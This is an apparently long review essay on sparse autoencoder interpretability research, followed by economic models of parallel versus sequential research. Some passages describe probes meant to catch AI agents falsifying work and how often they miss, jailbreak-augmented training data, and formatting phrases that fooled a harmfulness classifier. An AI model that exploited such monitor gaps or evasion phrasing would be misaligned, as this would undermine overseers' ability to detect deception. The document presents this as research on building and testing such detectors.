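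The version with the best editing score is also less random than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. If its similarity to its starting point can fall to 0.8, it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with that feature, which leaves a lot of room for learning. The dictionary whose directions could not move at all did much worse at editing. But this objection has limited force, because the editing score was still 0.681 when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with an arbitrary feature.

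The editing scores are also weak evidence of whether the features are real, because an edit that changes nothing should still score about 0.5 for preserving every other fact. In Llama-3-8B, one restricted dictionary explained none of the variance and classified at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527.

I think the classification result is the most damaging. Random directions achieved almost nine tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so one of them will probably correlate with almost any concept. Finding a latent that tracks a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the concept that way.

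### A different dictionary for every seed

If an SAE found the network's own features, a second training run should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same activations and changing only the random seed that sets their starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE.

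The other 70% may still be meaningful, because if a layer has many more features than the dictionary has latents, two dictionaries could each contain a different selection of real ones. Bricken and colleagues found a close match for their Arabic latent in a second model, trained from a different seed, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activity. Perhaps common and distinctive features turn up every time and the rest depend on chance, which would fit the results on artificial data. Either way, no single dictionary is a complete list of what the network uses. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up the activations.

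TopK SAEs were less consistent across seeds than older SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even with the same number of active latents. This is odd because TopK was by far the best at recovering known features from artificial data, and a method that recovers the true features must find the same ones with every seed. Real activations evidently differ from the artificial ones in some important way, so TopK's success on artificial data is little reason to trust it on a language model.

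### What the repairs fix

Shrinkage was the easiest of these flaws to fix. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) noted that the encoder both selects which latents are active and estimates how strongly, and that only the selection needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE separates the two steps and applies the penalty only to the first. This removed shrinkage in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the SAE needed about half as many active latents for similar reconstruction quality.

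Fixing shrinkage did not clearly make latents easier to understand. In a largely blind comparison of 342 latents, raters scored those from Gated SAEs an average of 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, a difference that could be due to chance. Fixing shrinkage also does not prevent absorption. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in Gemma Scope's SAEs, which are JumpReLU SAEs, a type equivalent to Gated SAEs with shared encoder weights. They also found it in TopK SAEs.

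Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are designed to reduce absorption. They nest small dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Training therefore encourages a general latent in the smallest dictionary to stay active on "short", even if a larger dictionary has a more specific latent for it. Bussmann and colleagues reported less absorption as a result. But on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered only 7–9% of features. They found a few more features of middling frequency but missed some of the most common ones. That data had no general and specific features, so the experiment couldn't test the design's main advantage, but it does show that reducing absorption doesn't solve the problem of rare features.

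Another approach is to let latents mix several features and separate them afterwards. Bussmann and others trained a second SAE on the latent directions of the first, and it split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Chanin and colleagues hoped that extensions of this method might undo absorption, but had not tested this.

Korznikov and colleagues propose testing every new kind of SAE by training the three restricted versions alongside it and reporting the gap on each measurement. Training one SAE took them about 12 hours on a single GPU, so the three comparisons would add about a day and a half of computing.

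## Sparse autoencoders compared with linear probes

Comparing a trained SAE with a randomised one shows whether training improved it, but not whether it is useful. Testing usefulness requires a downstream task and a simpler method as a baseline. In 2024 and 2025, several groups used the same kind of task, training a classifier on a model's activations to recognise something in the text, such as a harmful request. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with something as hard as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible on an easier task.

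### Why a few latents might generalise better

A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B is called dense because it can use all of the roughly 3,500 numbers in an activation. Some of what it learns is noise, meaning accidental patterns in the training examples, which enough data removes. Spurious correlations are more dangerous because they hold across the whole training distribution and break outside it. In an early version of the DeepMind data, the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe that relied on question marks would have passed tests on similar data but classified harmful questions as harmless.

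An SAE probe is a linear classifier that takes SAE latents as input, often only a handful, instead of raw activations. The DeepMind researchers assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would have one latent or a small cluster for each. A classifier restricted to those latents would have little opportunity to fit subtle spurious correlations in the data. They expected it to outperform a dense probe when the data changed, but not on ordinary test data, where the dense probe has more information and a direction fitted to the task.

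Most of these studies score classifiers by AUROC, as AxBench did for concept detection. If a classifier gives two harmful prompts scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC needs no threshold for raising an alarm, which makes methods easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a user would get.

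### Harmful requests in new disguises

For their March 2025 study, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying, to some of the harmful prompts. They also wrapped harmful-looking prompts in instructions that made them innocent, such as a request to count the words. This gave 4,046 training examples. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were not in the training set.

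At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. The best single latent from the original Gemma Scope SAE could not fit even the training set. The researchers suspected that this SAE lacked concepts specific to chat, because its training text contained no replies written by the model. Fine-tuning it on real chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Retraining from scratch on chats worked about as well, and adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

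The post gives two accounts of how many latents are enough. According to its summary, a probe needed about 20 to fit the training set. According to its results section, five or more largely closed the gap, although a small one usually remained. Both can be true if five latents nearly fit the training set and 20 fit it fully. In both accounts, probes that did nearly perfectly on familiar data were worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

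They also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes aren't limited to a set number of latents, so any remaining loss must come from information that the SAE discarded or distorted. The loss was 0.002 on ordinary test data but 0.048 on the shifted set, or 0.039 after fine-tuning. If these are differences in AUROC, like the post's other scores, a random harmless prompt outranks a random harmful one about once in 20 comparisons instead of once in 1,000. So an SAE can seem to lose almost nothing on familiar data but still lose information that a probe needs to generalise.

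The study was a weak test of whether SAEs could beat a dense probe, because the dense probe scored 0.999 and SAEs could at best tie it. The researchers had also used SAE latents to find and remove spurious patterns from the data, such as the question marks, which helped the dense probe. They acknowledge that this biased the comparison slightly against SAEs.

Afterwards the researchers were less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the values of whoever labels the prompts. If it is such a combination, the SAE may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Alternatively, the SAE may have represented the spurious patterns as cleanly as the real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents does not favour the real ones. This last possibility would undermine the original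 argument for sparse probes, however good the SAE.

### 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for an advantage over dense probes in settings where a dense probe might struggle. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement follows from another. For each task they selected the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to them. The main baseline was logistic regression on raw activations. The other baselines were logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

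They made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, flipping up to half of the training labels, and changing the test data, for instance by translating it.

For someone who can choose among several methods, whether adding SAE probes improves results matters more than whether they ever win. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to choose the best of the five baselines for each task, then recorded its score on separate test data. They repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the choices. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, they chose SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve.

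This procedure relies on validation data resembling test data, which it doesn't when the labels are wrong or the distribution changes. For those cases, the paper compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better on average with wrong labels, and it generally did worse on the eight tasks where the test distribution changed.

One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in a text. A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank the latents in a probe by relevance and removed the least relevant. This raised the score on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the probes had lost. The probes therefore failed mainly because relevant latents did not generalise, rather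 than because the probes had picked irrelevant ones.

Among eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer ones reconstruct activations better but had only slightly higher probing scores, and the upward trend in those scores was not statistically significant.

### How an early advantage disappeared

Kantamneni and Engels had first published a more optimistic version, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, based on a two-week project with just over 60 datasets. They later removed the title and added a note that their results were now "substantially more negative".

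| Setting | Early post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | SAE probes win 27% of comparisons, 35% with fewer than 34 examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | SAE probes win on over 40% of datasets with 30% of labels wrong, and over 60% with more | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | No advantage | No average gain |
| Changed test data | Mostly level, but much worse in other languages | Logistic regression generally better |
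| Finding faults in datasets | Latents reveal them | Logistic regression reveals them too |

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which SAEs looked promising until the researchers put more work into the baselines. Some of the SAEs' wins depended on knowing the test scores. When the researchers had to choose between an SAE probe and a baseline from validation data, as a user would, they could not reliably tell which was better.

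Another apparent advantage came from combining information across a whole text. Their main experiments used only the activation at the last token. Taking each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, which is called max-pooling, raised the share of datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines still saw only the last token. Max-pooling raw activations is a poor remedy, because a single coordinate of an activation usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum has none either. The team instead trained a baseline with two directions, *q* and *v*, that scores a text as

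Σ *wₜ* (*xₜ·v*), where the weights *wₜ* are the softmax of *xₜ·q*

Here *xₜ* is the activation at token *t*, and the softmax turns the values of *xₜ·q* into positive weights that add up to one. The baseline learns how to weight the tokens as well as what to detect in them. When both methods could use either last-token or pooled probes, SAE probes outperformed the baseline on 8.7% of the datasets.

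Stronger baselines don't account for every change in the table, because the post and the paper both used logistic regression as the baseline in the wrong-label experiments. The post used an SAE with a million latents, while the paper used one with 16,000. The paper also covered nearly twice as many datasets and judged results by the average rather than the number of wins. Any of these differences could have removed the SAE's advantage.

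### Unlearning and deception

Probing only reads activations, but Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to use SAEs to change what a model can do. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, they tried to stop two small Gemma models from answering questions about dangerous biology without harming the models' other knowledge. They used only questions that the model answered correctly under every ordering of the four options.

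In one case study, researchers edited a latent that responded to text about natural selection and fitness while the model answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero had no effect, and the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability. When they forced the latent to around −20 wherever it was active, the model switched to a wrong answer with equal confidence. Latents are never negative in ordinary use, so this edit pushes activations to values the SAE would never produce. It may have disrupted the model rather than removed the relevant knowledge.

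To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the chosen latents as triggers but replaced their directions with those of random latents. On one model the unlearning became much weaker, so the directions mattered. On the other model it worked just as well, which suggests that the SAE was only detecting biology and that almost any large disturbance would have worked.

Farrell and colleagues also compared the SAE method with an existing one that retrains weights in three layers. On the newer of the two models, both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. The SAE method did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, but it seemed to do less damage to the prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot. Others have kept trying, for example in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder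 Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes when it tested probes for deceptive behaviour in early 2025. Linear probes can still miss many cases when false alarms are kept rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) trained them to recognise when an AI agent falsifies something during a task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when it was set to flag 2% of innocent turns, and 18.9% when set to flag 1%. An agent may take thousands of innocent turns for each deceptive one, so even at the 1% rate, false alarms could far outnumber real cases.

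These studies and AxBench's steering results make a broad case against SAEs, but they are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both probing studies, and Conmy worked on the DeepMind study and the one on unlearning. All three studies and AxBench used SAEs from Gemma Scope. A flaw specific to those SAEs probably doesn't explain the results, though, because Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs.

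### Tasks where SAE probes won

Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE latents in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise prompts related to biological weapons. With max-pooling, latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on artificial prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The largest difference was on prompts translated into other languages or encoded as strings of characters, where the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations.

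Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this task may be one of the few that favour SAEs, or that max-pooled activations were too weak a baseline. Their own experiments support the second explanation, but they could not check it without Anthropic's data. Anthropic's team had presented its work as preliminary and still called raw activations a strong baseline.

*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (Nguyen et al., 2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is a more direct challenge. It describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, the team trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. SAE probes missed fewer items in the real messages than probes on raw activations did, including the attention-based kind that had removed much of the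 SAE probes' advantage in the earlier study. Rakuten, a large Japanese technology firm, put the SAE probes into use.

In this study, Goodfire evaluated its own product, and a small language model fine-tuned for the task did as well as the SAE probes on one measure and better on the other. But the study included strong baselines, and its setup of training on artificial data and testing on real data is common. It also doesn't clearly contradict the other studies. English-only data was the main case in which Goodfire's SAE probes had no advantage, and most of the data in the negative studies was in English.

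Differences in SAE training data may explain part of the disagreement. Goodfire trained its SAE on English and Japanese text, and Anthropic included extra biology text. The latent that missed "living room" in French came from an SAE trained mainly on English, and DeepMind's SAE improved when the researchers added chats to its training data. SAEs seem to do better when their training text resembles the text they are used on. That would suit a company with one application, but it makes a single general-purpose SAE less appealing.

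Goodfire's result is also poor evidence for the original argument about sparsity. Its classifier was a collection of decision trees with access to all 32,768 latents, so a restriction to a few latents was not the reason it generalised well.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, examines a similar disagreement between Kantamneni and colleagues and another team that had found SAE classifiers better on Gemma. Both teams had tried pooling across tokens, so pooling alone cannot explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that finding the cause would require matching the two teams' experiments on model, data, choice of latents and classifier.

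### What the comparisons refuted

The least supported claim is that latents from existing SAEs capture a model's concepts so well that a few of them make a more robust classifier than the raw activations. For concepts that people can already name and label, this was false on most of the tasks tested, in two model families. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but too few to support the claim in general.

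The comparisons are weaker evidence about whether SAEs find real features. One reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that even an ideal SAE, with every feature of a layer in its dictionary, might do worse than a linear probe. The tests used one layer for all tasks, and a model may represent a concept at a different layer or not at all. In that case, a dense probe can combine hundreds of weakly related features, while a probe limited to 16 SAE latents cannot. Another participant agreed in principle but doubted that trying more layers would change much. If an ideal SAE could fail these tests, the results are only modest evidence that SAEs are bad, though they are still good evidence that someone who wants a classifier should train a linear probe first.

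The results don't refute superposition either. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that under superposition linear probes should also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Three features with the directions from the earlier SAE example, A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), are enough to show why:

| Features present | Activation |
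|---|---|
| A with strength 1, B with strength 3 | (−0.5, 2.6) |
| B with strength 1 | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| C with strength 1 | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| A with strength 1, C with strength 3 | (−0.5, −2.6) |

All four activations lie on one vertical line, with the two that lack A between the two that contain it, so no linear probe for A can separate the two pairs. A probe trained only on the first two rows would learn that a high second number means A, and would fail on the last row. An SAE encoder that compares each activation with A's direction also fails, because the dot product in the first row is −0.5. But if at most two features are present, and only in positive amounts, exactly one combination of features produces each activation. Sparse coding can find it by searching for the best combination separately for each input.

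Barin-Pacela and colleagues give a larger example with a million concepts, 100 of them present at once. Recovering the concepts takes about 920 dimensions with sparse coding and about 20,000 with a linear method. A typical model has around 4,000. The formulas behind these figures hold only up to unknown constant factors, which they set to one, so the comparison is rough.

In their experiments on artificial data, sparse coding worked almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the true directions. It still fell short with the directions learned by SAEs, so the SAEs' main fault was in their dictionary (the set of learned directions) rather than their encoder. Classical methods learned better dictionaries at small scale but also failed as the number of concepts grew. On real activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, sparse coding with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised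 method to beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat one type of SAE on all eight datasets.

These are early results, and other attempts to improve on standard SAEs have had less success. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant designed to keep the information that linear classifiers need. It brought no improvement on 113 probing tasks when the probes could use one, two or five latents, though the experiment compared only one pair of SAEs on a small model. The tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled are still in use, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores sparse coding on a set of the same size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists a test based on theirs among the metrics of SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests.

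### Concepts that nobody has labelled

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern known concepts and that SAEs are better suited to finding unknown ones. An auditor might use them to find which factors bias a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might use them to find which details in a set of records predict an outcome. Smith and colleagues also name model auditing and generating hypotheses about labelled texts as promising uses.

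*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied both a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and a linear probe to a network trained on neutrino data. The probe predicted errors in the estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, whereas no single SAE latent passed the study's tests for predicting those errors. But the SAE separated clean from auxiliary detector activity without any labels.

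The best-supported use of sparse autoencoders so far is finding faults in datasets. Anthropic's team looked at which latents its classifier relied on and found that it treated instructions about academic formatting, such as a word limit and italic keywords, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The team then added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, in three versions each, and the classifier rated almost all of the 900 results harmless. The same additions also fooled the classifier trained on raw activations, so the latents had exposed a weakness in the data that both classifiers shared. An attack built from phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", the examples that most activated important raw coordinates, worked far less well.

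Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries, then found that they had not needed the SAE. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the best latent responded mostly to full stops, and it could tell the texts apart because more of the ChatGPT ones ended with a full stop. They later ran a logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too responded most to punctuation. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent led them to sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, but logistic regression also found such sentences.

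The latent had one advantage on the grammar data. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels on 1,000 of the sentences. On these disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the language models far more often than logistic regression did, presumably because the latent could not fit the wrong labels. But all the classifiers had about the same accuracy over the whole set, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labeled sentences.

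These cases weaken the claim that only SAEs can find such faults, but they don't show that linear probes are equally good at finding them. A probe gives one direction, and reading its top examples will mostly reveal the strongest pattern. Kantamneni and Engels doubt that this method would reveal a spurious pattern that was only the second or third most important. An SAE splits the classifier's evidence into parts that someone can inspect one at a time, and public websites already describe what many of the latents respond to. They also found the SAE considerably easier to use. They suggest a benchmark in which people must do a lot of such investigation in a short time, where SAEs might do better.

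## How parallel and sequential testing differ in theory

Researchers had to build and test each method described so far and persuade others to accept the result. Whether a larger field could have done this sooner depends on which steps had to wait for earlier ones. AI safety researchers who worry about serial time have considered this question in general terms, as have economists who study how firms and governments should schedule uncertain research.

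### A programme that takes at least 25 years

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a toy model of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Suppose solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four parts that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help.

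The four parts can run at the same time, so the whole programme needs at least 25 years, compared with a century if they ran one after another. Forty people could finish it in 25 years, with four on the long parts and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people could not finish it any sooner.

Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work as well as people do, is 26 years away. The forty people finish with a year to spare. If AGI arrives two years sooner, all four long parts are still unfinished, even if whatever brought AGI forward also completed the 900 person-years of divisible work immediately. The programme would gain far more labour than it lost, but the extra labour would not shorten the long parts.

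Soares argued against researchers who speed up AI development and justify it by claiming that their work helps alignment even more. His conclusion depends on how close the deadline is. With 40 years to go, losing two years would do no harm, and with 20, the programme would fail anyway. His model also treats alignment as all or nothing. One reader suggested that cruder alignment methods might be enough, provided they stayed slightly ahead of the AI systems of the day and researchers could use those systems to improve them.

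It is harder to tell which work belongs to the 900 person-years and which to the 100. As a rule of thumb, Soares expects work to be more parallel the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and more serial the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of parallel work is a large number of people studying an AI's thinking with good transparency tools, which is roughly what many interpretability researchers hope to do. But another reader replied that first working out how to interpret a type of network may be serial. I think both are right, because many people can use a finished tool at once, but the tool may have to go through several versions first.

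### Bad framings, and researchers who don't stack

Soares expects long serial stretches because, in his reading of the history of science, technical fields often advance by building on concepts that are subtly wrong. This work trains a new generation who understand the problem clearly and are young enough to approach it differently, and they replace the old concepts. He sees this pattern in analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. A field that has to go through it three times will not finish in five years, however many people work in it.

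If he is right, nobody can expose a bad framing at the outset, because people can't state the alternative until they have worked with the wrong one for a while. The evidence is rather thin, since it consists of famous cases from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be unusually serial. One reader pointed out that engineering is typically much more parallel, as the rapid advance of technology in wartime suggests. Another answered that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, since nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

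Soares also argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher capable of leading a programme starts a different one. Assistants and close collaborators might double a leader's speed, but a second leader adds almost nothing to the first one's programme. He tried several ways to get leaders to work in one direction, without success. If every programme needed exactly 30 years to succeed, running a hundred in parallel would still take 30 years.

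He admits that this is a crude model and that real paths have different lengths. This variation matters more than he suggests. If each path takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely, then on average one researcher needs 30 years, the fastest of four independent researchers needs 18, and the fastest of nine needs 14. Adding researchers can't bring the time below ten years, and the gains shrink quickly, but working in parallel can still save a lot of time even when the researchers' efforts don't stack.

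Under the toy model, the long serial parts should get priority. A further objection is that this assumes the planner knows which parts those are. The planner may need results from parallel work to decide where to put researchers, and in that case cannot sort the tasks in advance.

The atomic bomb programme shows how unreliable early rankings of research approaches can be. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that the United States initially supported five methods of producing fissionable material, expecting each to cost about $100 million. Between 1940 and 1943, experts changed their ranking of the methods' promise several times. Centrifuges were among the favourites in December 1941, but they proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled the production plant eleven months later. A planner who had assigned everyone to a favourite like this could easily have lost a year.

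### Paying for speed with extra trials

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Nelson (1959) recommended running competing projects in parallel during the early, cheap stages of development. He thought this made most sense when the project sought a large advance, when nobody knew which approach was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

Scherer retells the fighter aircraft example from Nelson's better-known 1961 article. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months before it works. The developer picks a poor design only if no prototype reveals a good one. The last column below adds Nelson's charge of $1 million for each month of waiting.

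| Strategy | Average cost ($ million) | Average months | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 148 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second makes the developer less likely to be stuck with a poor design. A third costs more than it saves in development, but the shorter wait makes up for it. Nelson compared only simultaneous prototypes, so Scherer added the last row, in which the developer builds another prototype only when the previous one disappoints. This strategy is the cheapest and the slowest, so it makes sense if delay matters little.

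In Nelson's example, testing one design reveals nothing about the others. Most of Scherer's calculations make the same assumption, but they measure the cost of delay by the benefits people miss while waiting. The best number of trials to run at once is higher when the result is more valuable and each trial is less likely to succeed.

In Scherer's model, splitting trials into successive rounds was more profitable than running them all together, even without any learning. Each trial takes a year and has a 1% chance of success. For one level of benefits, the best single-round plan has 108 trials and a 66% chance of success. The best two-round plan allows for 174 trials and has an 83% chance of success, but it cancels the second half if the first succeeds. The average development time rises from 1 year to 1.42. Adding the second round raised profits substantially, while a third and fourth added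 little.

Scherer's earlier work also considered trials that affect one another. The case for running trials one after another is stronger if completed trials improve the chances of later ones, while the case for running them in parallel is stronger if teams working at the same time can borrow each other's ideas. Parallel trials are worth less when one organisation runs them all and favours the same broad approach in each.

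### Which trial should come first

Sequential testing requires choosing an order for the trials. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) compares the trials to closed boxes with unknown rewards. Opening a box costs a fee and takes time. The searcher can stop at any point and keeps only the best reward found.

In his example, a firm wants a cheaper way to make something. Process alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Process omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha is worth 55.5 by itself and omega only 19.7, yet the firm should start with omega, because that order is worth 56.3 on average, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. The firm can stop if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if it fails.

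Weitzman proved that a simple rule gives the best order for opening the boxes. Each box has a reservation price, which is the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward as a fallback. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once her best reward so far beats the reservation price of every closed box. By his formula, omega's reservation price is about 58.0 and alpha's is about 55.8. When all successes are worth the same and delay doesn't matter, the rule reduces to trying the option with the highest chance of success per unit of cost.

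Each box can have its own cost and delay, but the rule assumes that the searcher opens one box at a time and that the boxes' contents are independent. Weitzman lists parallel search and learning across boxes among his omissions. He thought it plausible that the searcher should open a box earlier if it reveals a lot about the others, but he found this hard to turn into a rule. In *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, Adam (1999) later showed that reservation prices remain optimal for many kinds of learning. For research, Weitzman's remark suggests running a test early if its result bears on many methods, even if the method being tested isn't the most promising.

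### Ruling out candidates in batches

Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, combined parallel testing with a simple kind of learning. In their model, exactly one of *N* candidate designs is right, and a perfect test shows whether a given candidate is the right one, so each failure makes the remaining candidates more likely to be right. Each test costs *c*, and each round of tests adds a delay that costs *d*, however many tests it contains.

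Suppose there are 12 equally likely candidates, with *c* = 1 and *d* = 4. Testing all of them at once costs 12 + 4 = 16. Testing one at a time takes 6.5 rounds on average and costs 32.5. It is better to test eight and, if none is right, the other four. The second round is needed only a third of the time, so the average cost is 12 + 8/3, or about 14.7. In general, when candidates are equally likely, each batch should be smaller than the one before by about *d*/*c*, which is 4 here. The best number of batches is roughly

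½ + √(¼ + 2*cN*/*d*)

counting the last one, which can be empty. The formula gives three for this example: eight, four and none.

Cheaper tests therefore favour larger batches, while faster tests favour smaller ones because running them in sequence takes less time. Loch and colleagues give drug discovery as an example of the first effect. Once chemists could make and test compounds cheaply, firms went from perhaps five or ten at a time to hundreds or thousands. Car designers, by contrast, can get results from computer simulations almost immediately, so they have more reason to learn from one design before trying the next.

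Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test gives the correct result 90% of the time, for right and wrong candidates alike, then one of the 12 candidates that passes has only a 45% chance of being the right one. Whether such errors favour parallel testing is unclear. A 1999 draft of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* concluded that they do, because testers learn less from each round and a sequential tester therefore needs more rounds. The published abstract reaches the opposite conclusion. One possible argument for the published view is that unreliable tests have to be repeated, and people who wait for results can repeat only the tests that matter.

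The structure of the thing being tested also affects how long the search takes and how easily it can be shared. Loch and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a thief faces a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, and on average the thief has to try half of them. If each dial is faulty and clicks at the right setting, the thief can solve the dials separately, in about 500 tries altogether. Ten thieves with a dial each would need about 50 tries apiece.

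### Ten approaches, or three in a chain

Suppose a problem has ten independent approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, and each takes 18 months to test. If ten teams test them in parallel, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, after 18 months. One team testing an unlimited supply of such approaches one at a time needs five tests on average to find a success, which takes 90 months.

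The parallel teams have an 11% chance of finding nothing. If they run another ten tests each time all ten fail, their average time to a success is about 20 months. They also run 11.2 tests on average, more than twice as many as the single team. Nelson and Scherer describe this tradeoff, in which extra work produces an earlier result.

Now suppose there are three ideas, and people think of the second and third only because the one before failed. At 18 months each, the three tests take 54 months, however many people work in the field. A second team can't work ahead while the first idea is being tested, because nobody has thought of the second idea yet. The only way to save time is to shorten the tests. If each took six months, all three would take 18 months.

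Parallel work also loses much of its advantage when approaches fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten approaches rely on one assumption that has a 25% chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has an 80% chance of working, and if it is false, none can work. Each approach still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 89% to about 25%, because trying more approaches doesn't help if the assumption is false. If a single team tried the approaches one at a time, the first failure would lower the next one's chance from 20% to 5%. The team could then look for an approach that doesn't need the assumption, whereas in parallel testing the other nine teams would be committed for 18 months.

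### How much work a field can use at once

Growth economists often describe the diminishing returns from parallel research with an exponent, λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ¾, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by a thousand makes progress about 178 times as fast. The value is uncertain because slower progress per researcher may mean either that people are getting in each other's way or that the remaining ideas are harder to find. Researchers might also do the most divisible tasks first, in which case each newcomer would help less than the exponent implies.

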